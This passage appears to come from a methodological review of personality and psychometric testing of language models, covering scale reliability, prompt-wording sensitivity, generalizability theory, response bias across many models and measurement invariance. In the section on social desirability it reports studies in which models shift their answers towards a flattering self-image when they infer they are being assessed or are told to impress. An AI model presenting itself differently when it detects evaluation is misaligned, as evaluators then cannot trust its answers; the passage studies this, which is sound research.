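Scale length explains another apparent contradiction. Serapio-García and colleagues found an alpha of 0.92 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's extraversion, which they rate "excellent". Petrov and colleagues found 0.58, which would count as poor on the same scheme. The first study used the IPIP-NEO, which has 60 extraversion items, and the second used the BFI, which has 8. An alpha of 0.92 from 60 items implies an average correlation between items of about 0.16, and eight items with that correlation have an alpha of 0.60. The studies also used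 different wordings and ways of reading the answers, but the difference in length is enough to explain the gap.

Petrov and colleagues also fitted a confirmatory five-factor model to the BFI answers. They reported RMSEA, the IFI (similar to CFI) and the goodness-of-fit index (GFI), which is roughly the share of the observed variances and covariances that the model reproduces.

| Respondents | GFI | IFI | RMSEA |
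|---|---|---|---|
| People in the BBC survey | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5, 150 generic personas | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, 150 generic personas | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5, 1,000 demographic personas | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, 1,000 demographic personas | estimation failed | | |

The human data also miss the usual cutoffs, so Petrov and colleagues compared the rows with one another. GPT-3.5 with demographic personas came closest to the human data on GFI and RMSEA. It also had some of the lowest alphas, as the reliability paradox would predict. GPT-4 with generic personas had the worst GFI and RMSEA, although most of its loadings were comparable to the human ones, except on neuroticism, where all but one were below 0.40.

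The difference in sample size distorts the comparison further, because GFI is lower in small samples. By a standard approximation, a perfectly correct five-factor model of 44 items would have an average GFI of about 0.79 with 150 respondents and 0.96 with 1,000. Sample size alone therefore put the generic personas at a disadvantage. Running 150 of the demographic personas through the same analysis would have made the comparison fairer.

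For GPT-4, the factor model fit poorly with one kind of persona, and the software could not estimate it with the other. Petrov and colleagues concluded that neither kind recovered the expected structure. That conclusion holds for these two sets of personas, but the results differed so much between them that it may not hold for others.

### Wording, option order and negation

Petrov and colleagues kept the wording fixed because Serapio-García and colleagues had found that wording made little difference. Other researchers have tested this by changing the wording but not the role, and their results conflict.

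The most favourable results come from Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. They gave the BFI to four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, in all 2,500 combinations of five instructions, five phrasings of the items, ten languages, five styles of option label and two option orders. GPT-3.5 Turbo's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across these combinations, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 across people. The average score for each single choice, such as English or Roman numerals, differed from the average for all other configurations by more than 0.15 points in only 7 of 135 comparisons.

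About 3% of configurations gave very different scores. Huang and colleagues linked nearly all of them to numbered options in descending order and to prompts in Arabic and Chinese. They suspected that the model had trouble matching the numbers to their meanings in those languages. Averaging scores for each prompt feature separately can hide such cases, because they arise only when several features are combined.

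Huang and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo had satisfactory internal consistency, the property that researchers usually assess with alpha, but said that alpha cannot be used when the items are reworded and translated. Alpha can be computed from their table of 2,500 rows, but the usual interpretation would be backwards. The rows differ only in wording, which should make no difference, so a high alpha would mean that wording shifts all the items of a trait together.

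The comparison with people also needs care, because the same sensitivity to wording does more harm when the models being compared are similar. Differences in wording change a score with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a variance of about 0.09. If the models differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.7, a single wording gives a reliability of 0.84. If they differ by only 0.3, reliability falls to 0.50.

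Shu and colleagues looked at individual answers instead of averaged scores and found much less consistency. They rewrote 39 questionnaires as 693 yes-or-no questions and put them to 17 models, all now superseded, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Trivial changes to the prompt made some models fail. Falcon-7B gave a valid answer to every question in the standard format, but to none when a space replaced the line break after a colon.

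Fifteen models were then tested on whether they answered consistently when the question changed. Most gave the same answer at least 70% of the time when the two options were swapped, but they handled negation less well. A model that agrees with "I enjoy parties" should disagree with "I do not enjoy parties", but 10 of the 15 models reversed their answers about half the time or less, no better than guessing. Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed a threshold of 60% on all four consistency tests.

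Negating the questions exposes a failing that improves scores on the other tests. A model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent when the order of the options changes, but it contradicts itself whenever a question is negated.

Shu and colleagues prompted ten models with personas that ranged from "You are a normal person" to a list of 35 characteristics. Consistency under negation fell on average with every persona, but it sometimes rose on questionnaires about the trait that the persona described, such as extraversion for an extravert.

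People also react to wording, so a fair test needs human participants as well. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* gave reworded versions of personality questionnaires to both people and language models. It concluded that the models' answers were highly sensitive to the wording.

Schwager and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of wording and role on the same scale, which none of the studies above did. They tested 13 small open models of up to 14 billion parameters with five personas, using five equivalent versions each of the persona text, the task instruction, the item and the option labels. They reworded the persona texts themselves and took the other versions from published research. Combining these versions gives 625 prompts for each item and persona.

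One study compared the probabilities a model gave the five ratings under different prompts and measured the distance between them in rating steps. For example, if the model answers "4" with 100% probability under one prompt, but splits 60% to 40% between "4" and "5" under another, the distance is 0.4 steps. Two prompts with the same meaning were on average between 0.5 and 1.05 steps apart on the BFI, depending on the model. Changing the instructions or option labels usually shifted the ratings more than rewording the item or persona.

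Schwager and colleagues then divided the explained variation between the personas and the four kinds of wording. Wording accounted for more than half of it for many items. Its share was smaller in larger models, but still exceeded half for some items at 14 billion parameters. This share adds together four sources of variation, while the personas are only one, and it depends on which five personas the researchers picked. They acknowledge that the persona descriptions may have contained too little about the traits being measured. More extreme personas would have lowered wording's share without making any model less sensitive to wording.

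The conflict with Huang and colleagues arises partly because they averaged eight to ten items per scale, which cancels much of the variation that affects single items. If a new option label pushes all ratings upwards, averaging equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items cancels that shift too. Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a leading commercial system in its day, while Schwager and colleagues tested only small models. The method used by Schwager and colleagues would work on larger models, including those whose probabilities are unavailable, if researchers sampled each answer repeatedly.

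### Splitting the variance with generalizability theory

Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory for psychologists in a 1972 book, two decades after his paper on alpha. The theory splits the single error term of classical test theory into components, such as wording, item and run, and is used to estimate how stable a score would be if each of them changed.

The researcher starts with a crossed design, in which every role is paired with every wording and every item, ideally with several runs of each combination. An analysis of variance then estimates how much each source contributes to the variance in answers. Here is an invented example, with items presented separately and reverse-keyed answers already flipped. The variances are for a single answer, in squared rating points.

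| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.10 | Some roles score higher on every item and in every wording |
| Wording | 0.08 | Some wordings give higher scores for every role |
| Item | 0.30 | Some items get higher ratings throughout |
| Role × wording | 0.06 | The differences between roles change with the wording |
| Role × item | 0.20 | Roles react to particular items |
| Wording × item | 0.10 | Wordings affect particular items |
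| Role × wording × item | 0.06 | Reactions specific to one combination |
| Run | 0.10 | Chance variation when the same prompt is repeated |

Suppose the researcher wants to rank the roles by their average over i items, w wordings and r runs. Only components that change the differences between roles count as error, and averaging reduces each of them:

error = role × wording / w + role × item / i + role × wording × item / (w × i) + run / (w × i × r)

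On the right-hand side, the named terms stand for the variances in the table. The generalizability coefficient is the variance between roles as a share of the total:

G = role variance / (role variance + error)

For ten items, one wording and one run, the error is 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.006 + 0.01 = 0.096, so G is 0.10/0.196, or 0.51. If the researcher instead wants to interpret the score itself, for example to say that a role scores 3.8, the general effects of wording and item also count as error. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) calls the corresponding coefficient the index of dependability.

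Once the researcher has estimated the variances, the same formulas predict the results of other designs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that this is especially useful with language models, because more items, wordings or runs all cost the same thing, extra calls to the model. With ten items, the example gives:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Answers per role | G | Index of dependability |
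|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 50 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 1 | 200 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Running one wording twenty times hardly helps, because random variation between runs is not the main source of error. Using twenty wordings instead, with the same total of 200 answers, raises G from 0.54 to 0.81.

In this example, alpha calculated across many roles, with one wording and one run, would be 0.82. This is higher than the G of 0.51 because, with a single wording, the role × wording variance is counted as real differences between roles. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes the same effect in essay scoring. Agreement between raters looks high when all the essays are on one topic, because differences specific to that topic no longer count as error.

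Mixing roles and wordings in the same table, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, makes alpha even harder to interpret. In the example, alpha is 0.84 when each combination of role and wording is a row. If the model ignored the roles, so that every variance involving them fell to zero, alpha would still be 0.80 from wording alone. Their data have a crossed structure, so a researcher could split the variance between biographies, phrases and formats, which would be more informative than any of the alphas.

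Run-to-run variation is the easiest component to isolate, because it only requires repeating the prompt for each persona. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) does this with GPT-5-mini. A large part of the model's answers was predictable from the persona, and only a small remainder was not. The study uses the repeated calls to test whether resampling can restore the differences between individuals that the model's answers lack. Random variation between runs cannot supply these stable differences, because a persona that scores high by chance in one run is no more likely to do so in the next.

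Like alpha, G has the weakness that it depends on how much the respondents differ. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a value of only 0.60 for one safety measure and attributes it to models scoring close to the maximum, not to disagreement between raters. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, reports a starker example from chatbots' brand recommendations. With five runs each, G was 0.96 for 250 different questions and 0.27 for five versions of one question about gifts. The interval around 0.27 runs from 0.00 to 0.52, and the paper's first version contained results from synthetic data that Żatuchin has since withdrawn. The contrast still fits the theory, since answers vary much more between different questions than between rewordings of one question. Researchers should therefore report the variances along with the coefficient.

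Researchers have so far applied the full method more to models as raters than as respondents. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several styles of prompt. They measured how far each rating was from an estimate of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, then split the variance of that gap by model, prompt, aspect and transcript. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of that variance. Most of the error was common to all the models, so a better prompt would have removed little of it. On a personality questionnaire, the same analysis could show whether differences between personas are large enough to remain when the wording changes.

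A large role variance does not show that roles differ in the way that people do. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested this on reading comprehension questions, where correct answers provide an outside standard. Models answered without a persona and as readers at three levels of ability. They scored barely higher as strong readers than as weak ones. The researchers then treated each model's four conditions as four respondents and calculated how well each question separated high scorers from low scorers. These values had no correlation with the same measure in real students (−0.006 on average). When the researchers instead took one condition from each of many models, the correlation rose to 0.21, which is still weak and came mainly from differences between the models.

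## Different models as respondents, and the bias towards one end of the scale

One row per language model is the closest of the four kinds of row to a human sample. Models already differ before anyone gives them a questionnaire, so the researcher does not have to write the differences into a prompt. A high alpha across models could therefore be evidence of a trait on which they really differ. Meyer and colleagues tested this on 56 models in June 2026 and found that the models differed mostly in response bias and much less in the traits.

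### Separating trait from bias

Meyer and colleagues assume that an answer, before any flipping, is made up as follows:

answer = m + k × (trait − m) + bias + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the rating scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. Each respondent has one trait value and one bias value across all items, while the noise varies from item to item.

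Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The mean answer to forward-keyed items is then trait + bias, and the mean answer to reverse-keyed items is 2m − trait + bias. A higher trait moves the two means in opposite directions, and a higher bias moves them in the same direction. This gives two estimates for each respondent:

trait estimate = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias estimate = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m

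Suppose a model's answers average 4.2 on forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.6 on reverse-keyed ones. It agrees both that it is the life of the party and that it doesn't talk a lot. Its trait estimate is 3.3, close to the midpoint, and its bias estimate is +0.9. The forward-keyed items alone would give an extraversion score of 4.2, and the reverse-keyed items alone would give 6 − 3.6 = 2.4.

The same equation leads to a test for a whole group of respondents. Across respondents, the covariance between the forward mean and the reverse mean equals the bias variance minus the trait variance. The correlation r between the two means is therefore negative if respondents differ more in the trait, and positive if they differ more in bias. The sign is correct even if trait and bias are related, because the extra terms cancel. If they are unrelated and there are enough items to average out the noise,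 r also gives the share of bias:

bias variance / (trait variance + bias variance) = (1 + r) / 2

This share leaves out the noise, so it describes only the systematic differences between respondents. Any remaining noise moves r towards 0 and the share towards 50%.

### Results from 56 models

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. They presented each item in a separate conversation, at temperature 0. The models took the 300-item IPIP-NEO, which 20,993 people had answered, and a set of questionnaires and choice tasks about risk, which 1,507 people had completed. Each trait or subscale counted as a separate instrument, making 29 in total.

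On all five personality traits, the correlation between forward and reverse means was strongly positive for models and strongly negative for people:

| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | −0.82 |

By the formula above, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the systematic variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the systematic variation between people. Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items, which is pure response bias. Without them, the correlations were still between 0.55 and 0.74. The ten proprietary models had weaker positive correlations than the open ones, but ten are too few for a separate test.

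The remaining variation does not all come from the trait. At a temperature of 0, the equation's noise term is mostly a model's own reaction to particular items. Kriegmair found such reactions in ratings of words. A model's unusual ratings on one dimension, such as arousal, were easier to predict from its own ratings on other dimensions than from other models' ratings. Models can therefore have individual response patterns that a trait score does not capture.

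Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the open models, the correlation between size and the absolute value of the bias ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits, and none was statistically significant. With 46 models, a correlation must reach about 0.29 to be significant, so a modest decline with size is quite possible. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. The proprietary models' typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

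Across all instruments with enough items of both kinds, the average absolute bias was 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones. Meyer and colleagues compare these figures with 0.09 for the average human respondent. That comparison favours people, because averaging over thousands of respondents cancels individual biases in opposite directions. The models' bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality traits (0.30), perhaps because training data contain more about personality questionnaires.

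### Reverse-keyed items and internal consistency

The other main result is that, if models differ mainly in bias, alpha should be high on a scale where every item has the same key and very low on a balanced scale, where half the items are reverse-keyed. The same reasoning applies to choice tasks. For example, if the riskier of two lotteries is option B in some problems and option A in others, a model that always picks B shows no consistent attitude to risk.

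The 29 instruments ranged from entirely forward-keyed to balanced. For the models, the share of reverse-keyed items in an instrument correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between its items, from which alpha is calculated. For people, the figure was −0.41. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which most researchers would take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one choice task. Several instruments are subscales of the same questionnaire, so the estimates are less precise than they would be with 29 independent instruments, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference between models and people.

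Meyer and colleagues checked whether their way of asking had produced the pattern. They varied whether a model could see earlier items, whether they read its written answer or its probabilities, and whether the options ran in the usual order. In another version, they put real people's answers to earlier items in the prompt and read the model's probabilities for the next item. Across ten such conditions, the correlation with the share of reverse-keyed items stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. It also changed little when they split the models at 7.5 billion parameters.

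Reversing the options for every item would probably not help. If a model tends to answer 5, and 5 now means "very inaccurate", its answers to all the items will still correlate. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the options for only half the items, which would separate bias from trait without new reverse-keyed items, but they have not tested this.

Difficulty with negation is another possible explanation, since many reverse-keyed items contain a "not" and models often handle negation badly. When Meyer and colleagues left out the reverse-keyed personality items with negations, the correlations between forward and reverse means changed by at most 0.08.

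The study ran each model once, deterministically, so it does not show how much the bias would vary under sampling. The proprietary models answered only under the standard conditions, which limits the prompting checks to open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Many of the 56 models are related, such as two sizes of Llama 3.1, so the sample has fewer than 56 independent respondents. The equation also has no term for other response biases, such as preferring the midpoint or both extremes.

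### Effects on alpha and factor fit

An invented example with ten items, each with a noise variance of 0.5, shows why alpha depends so much on keying. After the researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers, the trait moves every item in the same direction, but bias moves the flipped items in the opposite direction from the rest. The covariance between two items is therefore trait variance + bias variance if they have the same key, and trait variance − bias variance if they have opposite keys.

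If all ten items are forward-keyed, the average covariance is simply the sum of the two variances. If five are reverse-keyed, 20 of the 45 pairs have the same key and 25 have opposite keys, so the average covariance is the trait variance minus one ninth of the bias variance. Putting these averages into the formula for alpha gives:

| Trait variance | Bias variance | Keying | Alpha | Trait's share of the variance in total scores |
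|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | All forward | 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Half reversed | 0 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | All forward | 0.95 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Half reversed | 0.94 | 95% |

If all items are forward-keyed, alpha is the same whether respondents differ mainly in the trait or mainly in their bias towards one end of the scale. On a balanced scale, alpha is 0.94 when they differ mainly in the trait and 0 when they differ mainly in bias.

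In the last column, where bias dominates, the balanced scale has an alpha of 0, yet two thirds of the variance in its total scores comes from the trait. The bias cancels out of the total, but it still makes items with opposite keys covary negatively, which lowers alpha. Meyer and colleagues conclude that reliability vanishes on fully balanced instruments. Their conclusion holds for alpha, but the total score could still reflect small, real differences between models.

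A researcher can check for such differences by averaging each forward-keyed item with a flipped reverse-keyed one and calculating alpha from the pairs. The bias cancels within each pair, and in the example the five pairs have an alpha of 0.67. Ordinary alpha also depends on the number of items. With the same variances and 60 balanced items instead of ten, it would be 0.78, even though the variance of the bias is nine times that of the trait.

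Confirmatory factor analysis has the same weakness as alpha when all the items are forward-keyed. If models do not differ in the trait, the response equation becomes a constant plus bias plus noise, which is a one-factor model with bias as the factor. This model fits perfectly apart from sampling error, with an RMSEA of 0 and a CFI of 1, and every loading is positive. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the fit or the loadings that the factor is bias rather than extraversion.

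Reverse-keyed items make the problem visible. In the example with a trait variance of 0.1 and a bias variance of 0.9, a single factor fitted to the balanced scale has an RMSEA of about 0.14, a CFI of about 0.90, and loadings of 0.77 on the forward-keyed items and −0.77 on the flipped ones. The researcher can then represent the bias with a second factor that has the same loading on every raw answer. The software can estimate the trait and bias variances separately on a balanced scale, but only their sum if all the items are forward-keyed.

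High alpha across models can also occur when a scale has items keyed in both directions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports alphas above 0.93 for the scales of a questionnaire written for language models, in which about half of the rating items were reverse-keyed. If each scale kept roughly that balance, a simple bias towards one end could not have produced such values. Something else must have made the answers follow the keying, whether the intended traits or socially desirable responding.

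### Where the bias comes from

Meyer and colleagues found that some models favour high numbers and others low ones. Each model's bias was stable, most of all within a single questionnaire. People tend to agree with statements regardless of content, which psychologists call acquiescence. Developers train chatbots to be agreeable, so acquiescence would not be surprising in models. But given these results, Meyer and colleagues doubt that training models to please users explains the bias, although they tested no base models.

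Other evidence suggests that models do not simply copy the human tendency to agree. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) had five models, all now superseded, classify passages from legal documents in three languages. The models first chose between two labels, then answered yes-or-no questions about the first label. Braun concluded that in English they were biased towards "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

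The published counts support a slightly different conclusion, that in English the models became more likely to reject a label when asked whether they agreed or disagreed with it. GPT-4o chose the first label for 2,129 of 3,394 English passages. It answered "yes" 1,417 times when asked whether it agreed with that label, and "no" 1,476 times when asked whether it disagreed. If wording made no difference, both numbers would be 2,129. The other four models also shifted towards "no" on the first of these questions and "yes" on the second. Some of the shift may reflect a preference for the label that came first in the original question. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

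### One component across 45 questionnaires

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, another large study from 2026, examined what differences between models have in common across questionnaires. It gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, anxiety, values and inner speech. Most of the models were commercial chatbots, and each answered every item separately at a temperature of 1.

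The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, using the first factor or component in its answers, and then ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. If the 45 scores were unrelated, the first component would account for about 8% by chance with 50 models. The first component correlated above 0.5 in absolute value with 32 of the 45 scores. Most of the questionnaires therefore share it to a considerable degree, although they are supposed to measure different things.

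The researchers called this component the Pinocchio dimension because it seemed to reflect how readily a model claims to have inner experience. As part of their evidence, they also prompted the models to answer as a typical human, which lowered the variance between models by about 61% on average. They then calculated a new score from the original answers, giving more weight to items on which disagreement shrank most, such as those about mental images and inner speech. This score correlated at 0.86 with the component. The correlation is weaker support for their interpretation than it sounds, because both scores come from the same answers and the items given more weight also included some about persistence and appearance.

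Independent ratings of the items provide a better test. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, and 289 of these items could be matched to the models' answers. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, while socially desirable items, which would make a respondent look good, tended to correlate negatively. With all six properties in one regression, the standardised coefficients were 0.23 for inner life and −0.41 for social desirability, and the other four were indistinguishable from zero. Social desirability was thus at least as important as inner life. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the differences in how items related to the component.

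### Two dimensions instead of one

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, reanalysed the same data item by item. The first component accounted for only 19.2% of the variance and the second for 8.4%, so the 47.1% figure depends on first reducing each questionnaire to one score.

They also noticed that some questionnaires number their options in the opposite order, so that 1 means strong agreement. This may have affected the earlier regression. Of the ten items with the most negative correlations, seven come from the BIS/BAS scales, where 1 means "very true for me", and two from well-being scales that also start with agreement. "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit" correlates with the component at −0.70, whereas "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" correlates at +0.82. The opposite signs make sense if nobody recoded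 the answers. Recoding would not change the 47.1%, which does not depend on scoring direction, but it might change the coefficients for inner life and social desirability.

After recoding, Plisiecki and colleagues found two dimensions. One covers distress, loss of control and admissions such as wanting power, and the other covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. The distress dimension correlated at 0.89 with a general tendency to agree. Among the items that clearly belonged to it, agreement indicated distress on 226 and disagreement on only 14. With items this unbalanced, a model that reports distress looks almost the same as one that agrees with everything.

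Plisiecki and colleagues then wrote a new questionnaire with 24 items for each dimension. In 41 of the original models, alpha was between 0.82 and 0.94 for three different wordings, and scores for the same dimension correlated at 0.84 across wordings. But only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed. With so few, alpha would be 0.86 even with no trait at all, if bias made up half of each item's variance and noise the other half. The high correlation across wordings does not rule out bias as the explanation, because a stable bias would carry over from one wording to another. They acknowledge that raw scores still correlate at about 0.6 with the tendency to agree.

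Other results are harder to explain by bias alone. In a further sample of open models, 62 of 67 base models scored higher for warmth and meaning after training as assistants. The average rise was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with only 0.04 for distress. Both scales have the same number of reverse-keyed items, so a stronger tendency to agree should have raised both scores about equally. The base models needed a different answer format, which may have contributed to the change, but it is not obvious why the format would affect only one scale.

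### Social desirability as a trait

Social desirability differs from response bias because it depends on what an item means. A model that presents itself favourably agrees with "Start conversations" and disagrees with "Don't talk a lot". Its mean answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items move in opposite directions, as they would if it were extraverted. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, social desirability therefore counts as trait variance, and balanced keying does not remove it. If models differ in how favourably they present themselves, alpha can be high even on a balanced scale.

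Earlier work had already distinguished social desirability bias from a tendency to agree. *LLMs Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) found that models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire shifted towards the desirable end of the traits when the models could infer that someone was assessing their personality. The shift was 1.20 human standard deviations for GPT-4 and 0.98 for Llama 3, both now superseded. Reverse-coding all the questions reduced the shift but did not eliminate it, so a tendency to agree could explain only part of the effect.

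More recently, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried to prevent such shifts by changing the answer format. They gave nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the same 50 personas with known Big Five profiles. Each persona answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. The models either rated 60 statements one at a time or compared them in 30 pairs, rating which statement in each pair was more accurate and by how much. The two statements in a pair concerned different traits but were almost equally desirable.

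The instruction to make a good impression produced a statistically significant shift in all 45 comparisons (five traits in nine models) with ordinary ratings, but in only four with matched pairs. A model cannot agree with both statements in a pair, so this format also prevents uniform agreement, though a model might still favour the left or the right statement. The pairs recovered the personas' intended profiles somewhat less well than the ratings did, perhaps partly because there were 30 answers instead of 60.

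The experiment shows that models can easily make themselves look better on a rating scale when told to. It does not measure how much they do so without being told, or how much this varies between models. Only differences between models can raise alpha when each model is a row in the data.

### How far the two explanations conflict

Meyer and colleagues attribute most differences between models to response bias, whereas the study of 45 questionnaires attributes them partly to social desirability and claims of inner experience. These explanations seem to conflict, because Meyer and colleagues count social desirability as trait variance. If bias makes up 81% to 90% of the systematic variation, at most 19% is left for real traits and social desirability together.

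Some of the conflict disappears because the coefficient for social desirability describes which items correlate with the component, not how much of the difference between models it explains. Response bias could also produce that coefficient. A general tendency to agree would affect answers to unflattering statements, which most models reject, more than answers to flattering ones, which most chatbots agree with anyway. The unflattering items would then correlate most strongly with a component that was really response bias.

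A model that denies having feelings may reject both "Get stressed out easily" and "Am relaxed most of the time", since both describe a felt state. This would count as a bias towards low numbers in Meyer and colleagues' equation, even though the model was responding to what the items mean. Plisiecki and colleagues measure the tendency to agree with both words in pairs of opposites such as nervous and calm, so correcting for it may also remove some real differences in how much experience models claim to have.

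Having a model answer as someone else helps separate the two explanations. A model that favours low numbers regardless of content should still do so when answering as a typical human. In the data from 50 models, Plisiecki and colleagues looked at the 12 with the lowest distress scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, these models' average agreement with distress items was 0.07 when they answered as themselves and 0.41 when they answered as a human. For the 12 highest-scoring models, it hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.55. For the low-scoring models at least, the low answers depend on who the statement is about, which a fixed preference for low numbers can't explain.

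Claims of inner experience can't explain all of Meyer and colleagues' results either. They found the same dependence on keying in choices between lotteries, where neither option involves feelings. Their sample consisted mostly of small and medium-sized open models, which had more response bias than the proprietary ones. The other study tested mainly commercial chatbots. Response bias may therefore be the main influence on answers in the first group, while trained habits of self-description may matter more in the second. Testing this would require giving both groups the same balanced set of items, with equal numbers of statements about feelings and about behaviour.

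## Whether a scale measures the same thing in people and models

Researchers often compare a language model's average score with a human norm, for instance, reporting that a chatbot is more agreeable than most people. The comparison assumes that a given answer indicates the same amount of agreeableness in both. Psychologists use the term measurement invariance when a scale relates to its trait in the same way in two groups. They developed tests of invariance for comparing countries, languages and age groups, and researchers can apply the same tests to people and models.

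### Levels of invariance

In their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues use a formal definition that Meredith published in 1993:

F(answers | trait = t, group = g) = F(answers | trait = t)

F is the probability distribution of the answers, and the equation must hold for every trait level t and every group g. If a person and a model are equally extraverted, knowing which is the model should not help predict their answers. The groups may still differ in how extraverted they are. The definition also assumes that both groups have the trait, because otherwise "trait = t" has no meaning for one of them.

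Researchers compare the intercepts, loadings and error variances of the factor model used in CFA. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) describes a series of levels of invariance, each adding a requirement to the one before.

Configural invariance requires the same items to load on the same factors in people and models. The factor model has to fit acceptably in each group, and the standardised loadings should be at least about 0.3 to 0.4. Configural invariance alone doesn't permit any numerical comparison between the groups.

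Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a one-point difference in the trait changes the answer to each item by the same amount in people and models. Researchers can then compare how the trait covaries with other variables, for example whether extraversion covaries with reply length as strongly in models as in people. Intercepts don't affect this comparison, because adding a constant to every answer leaves the covariances unchanged.

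Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. Respondents with the same trait level then give the same answer on average to every item, whichever group they belong to, so researchers can compare the groups' average trait levels. Any comparison with human norms requires scalar invariance. Strict invariance also requires equal error variances. Meredith's definition implies strict invariance, but few applied researchers test it, because they don't need it to compare average trait levels.

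In this invented example, people and models have the same average score but different intercepts. Every loading is 1. Average extraversion is 3.5 rating points for people and 3.0 for models, but models rate every statement one point too high. This raises their intercepts by 1 on forward-keyed items and lowers the intercept by 1 on a reverse-keyed item after its ratings are flipped.

| Item | People: intercept + trait | Models: intercept + trait |
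|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | 0 + 3.5 = 3.5 | 1 + 3.0 = 4.0 |
| Start conversations | 0 + 3.5 = 3.5 | 1 + 3.0 = 4.0 |
| Feel comfortable around people | 0 + 3.5 = 3.5 | 1 + 3.0 = 4.0 |
| Don't talk a lot (flipped) | 0 + 3.5 = 3.5 | −1 + 3.0 = 2.0 |
| Average score | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A researcher who compared only average scores would conclude that people and models are equally extraverted, even though the models are half a point less extraverted.

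### The multi-group test

To test invariance, researchers usually fit one factor model to both groups at once (multi-group CFA) and add the equality requirements step by step. For group g, the model implies:

average answers = ν_g + Λ_g α_g

covariance matrix = Λ_g Φ_g Λ_gᵀ + Θ_g

Here ν contains the intercepts and α the factor means, and the other symbols mean the same as in an ordinary CFA. In the configural model, all parameters can differ between groups except those that fix each factor's zero point and unit. The metric model uses the same loadings Λ for both groups, and the scalar model also uses the same intercepts ν. With four items, one factor and two groups, the three models have 4, 7 and 10 degrees of freedom.

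The scalar model would fit the example badly because, with equal intercepts and loadings of 1, a difference in extraversion has to shift all four averages by the same amount. The differences in the example are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5.

Requiring parameters to be equal across groups never improves chi-square, so the researcher has to decide how much worse the fit may get. Chi-square is too sensitive to sample size for this purpose, so Cheung and Rensvold recommended fit indices in *Evaluating Goodness-of-Fit Indexes for Testing Measurement Invariance* (2002). Under the usual rule, a level of invariance holds if CFI falls by no more than about 0.01 from the level before. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, simulated data that were known not to be invariant and found that a stricter limit of 0.002 worked well. If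 CFI falls from 0.950 to 0.945 when the loadings are made equal, metric invariance holds under the 0.01 limit but not under the 0.002 limit.

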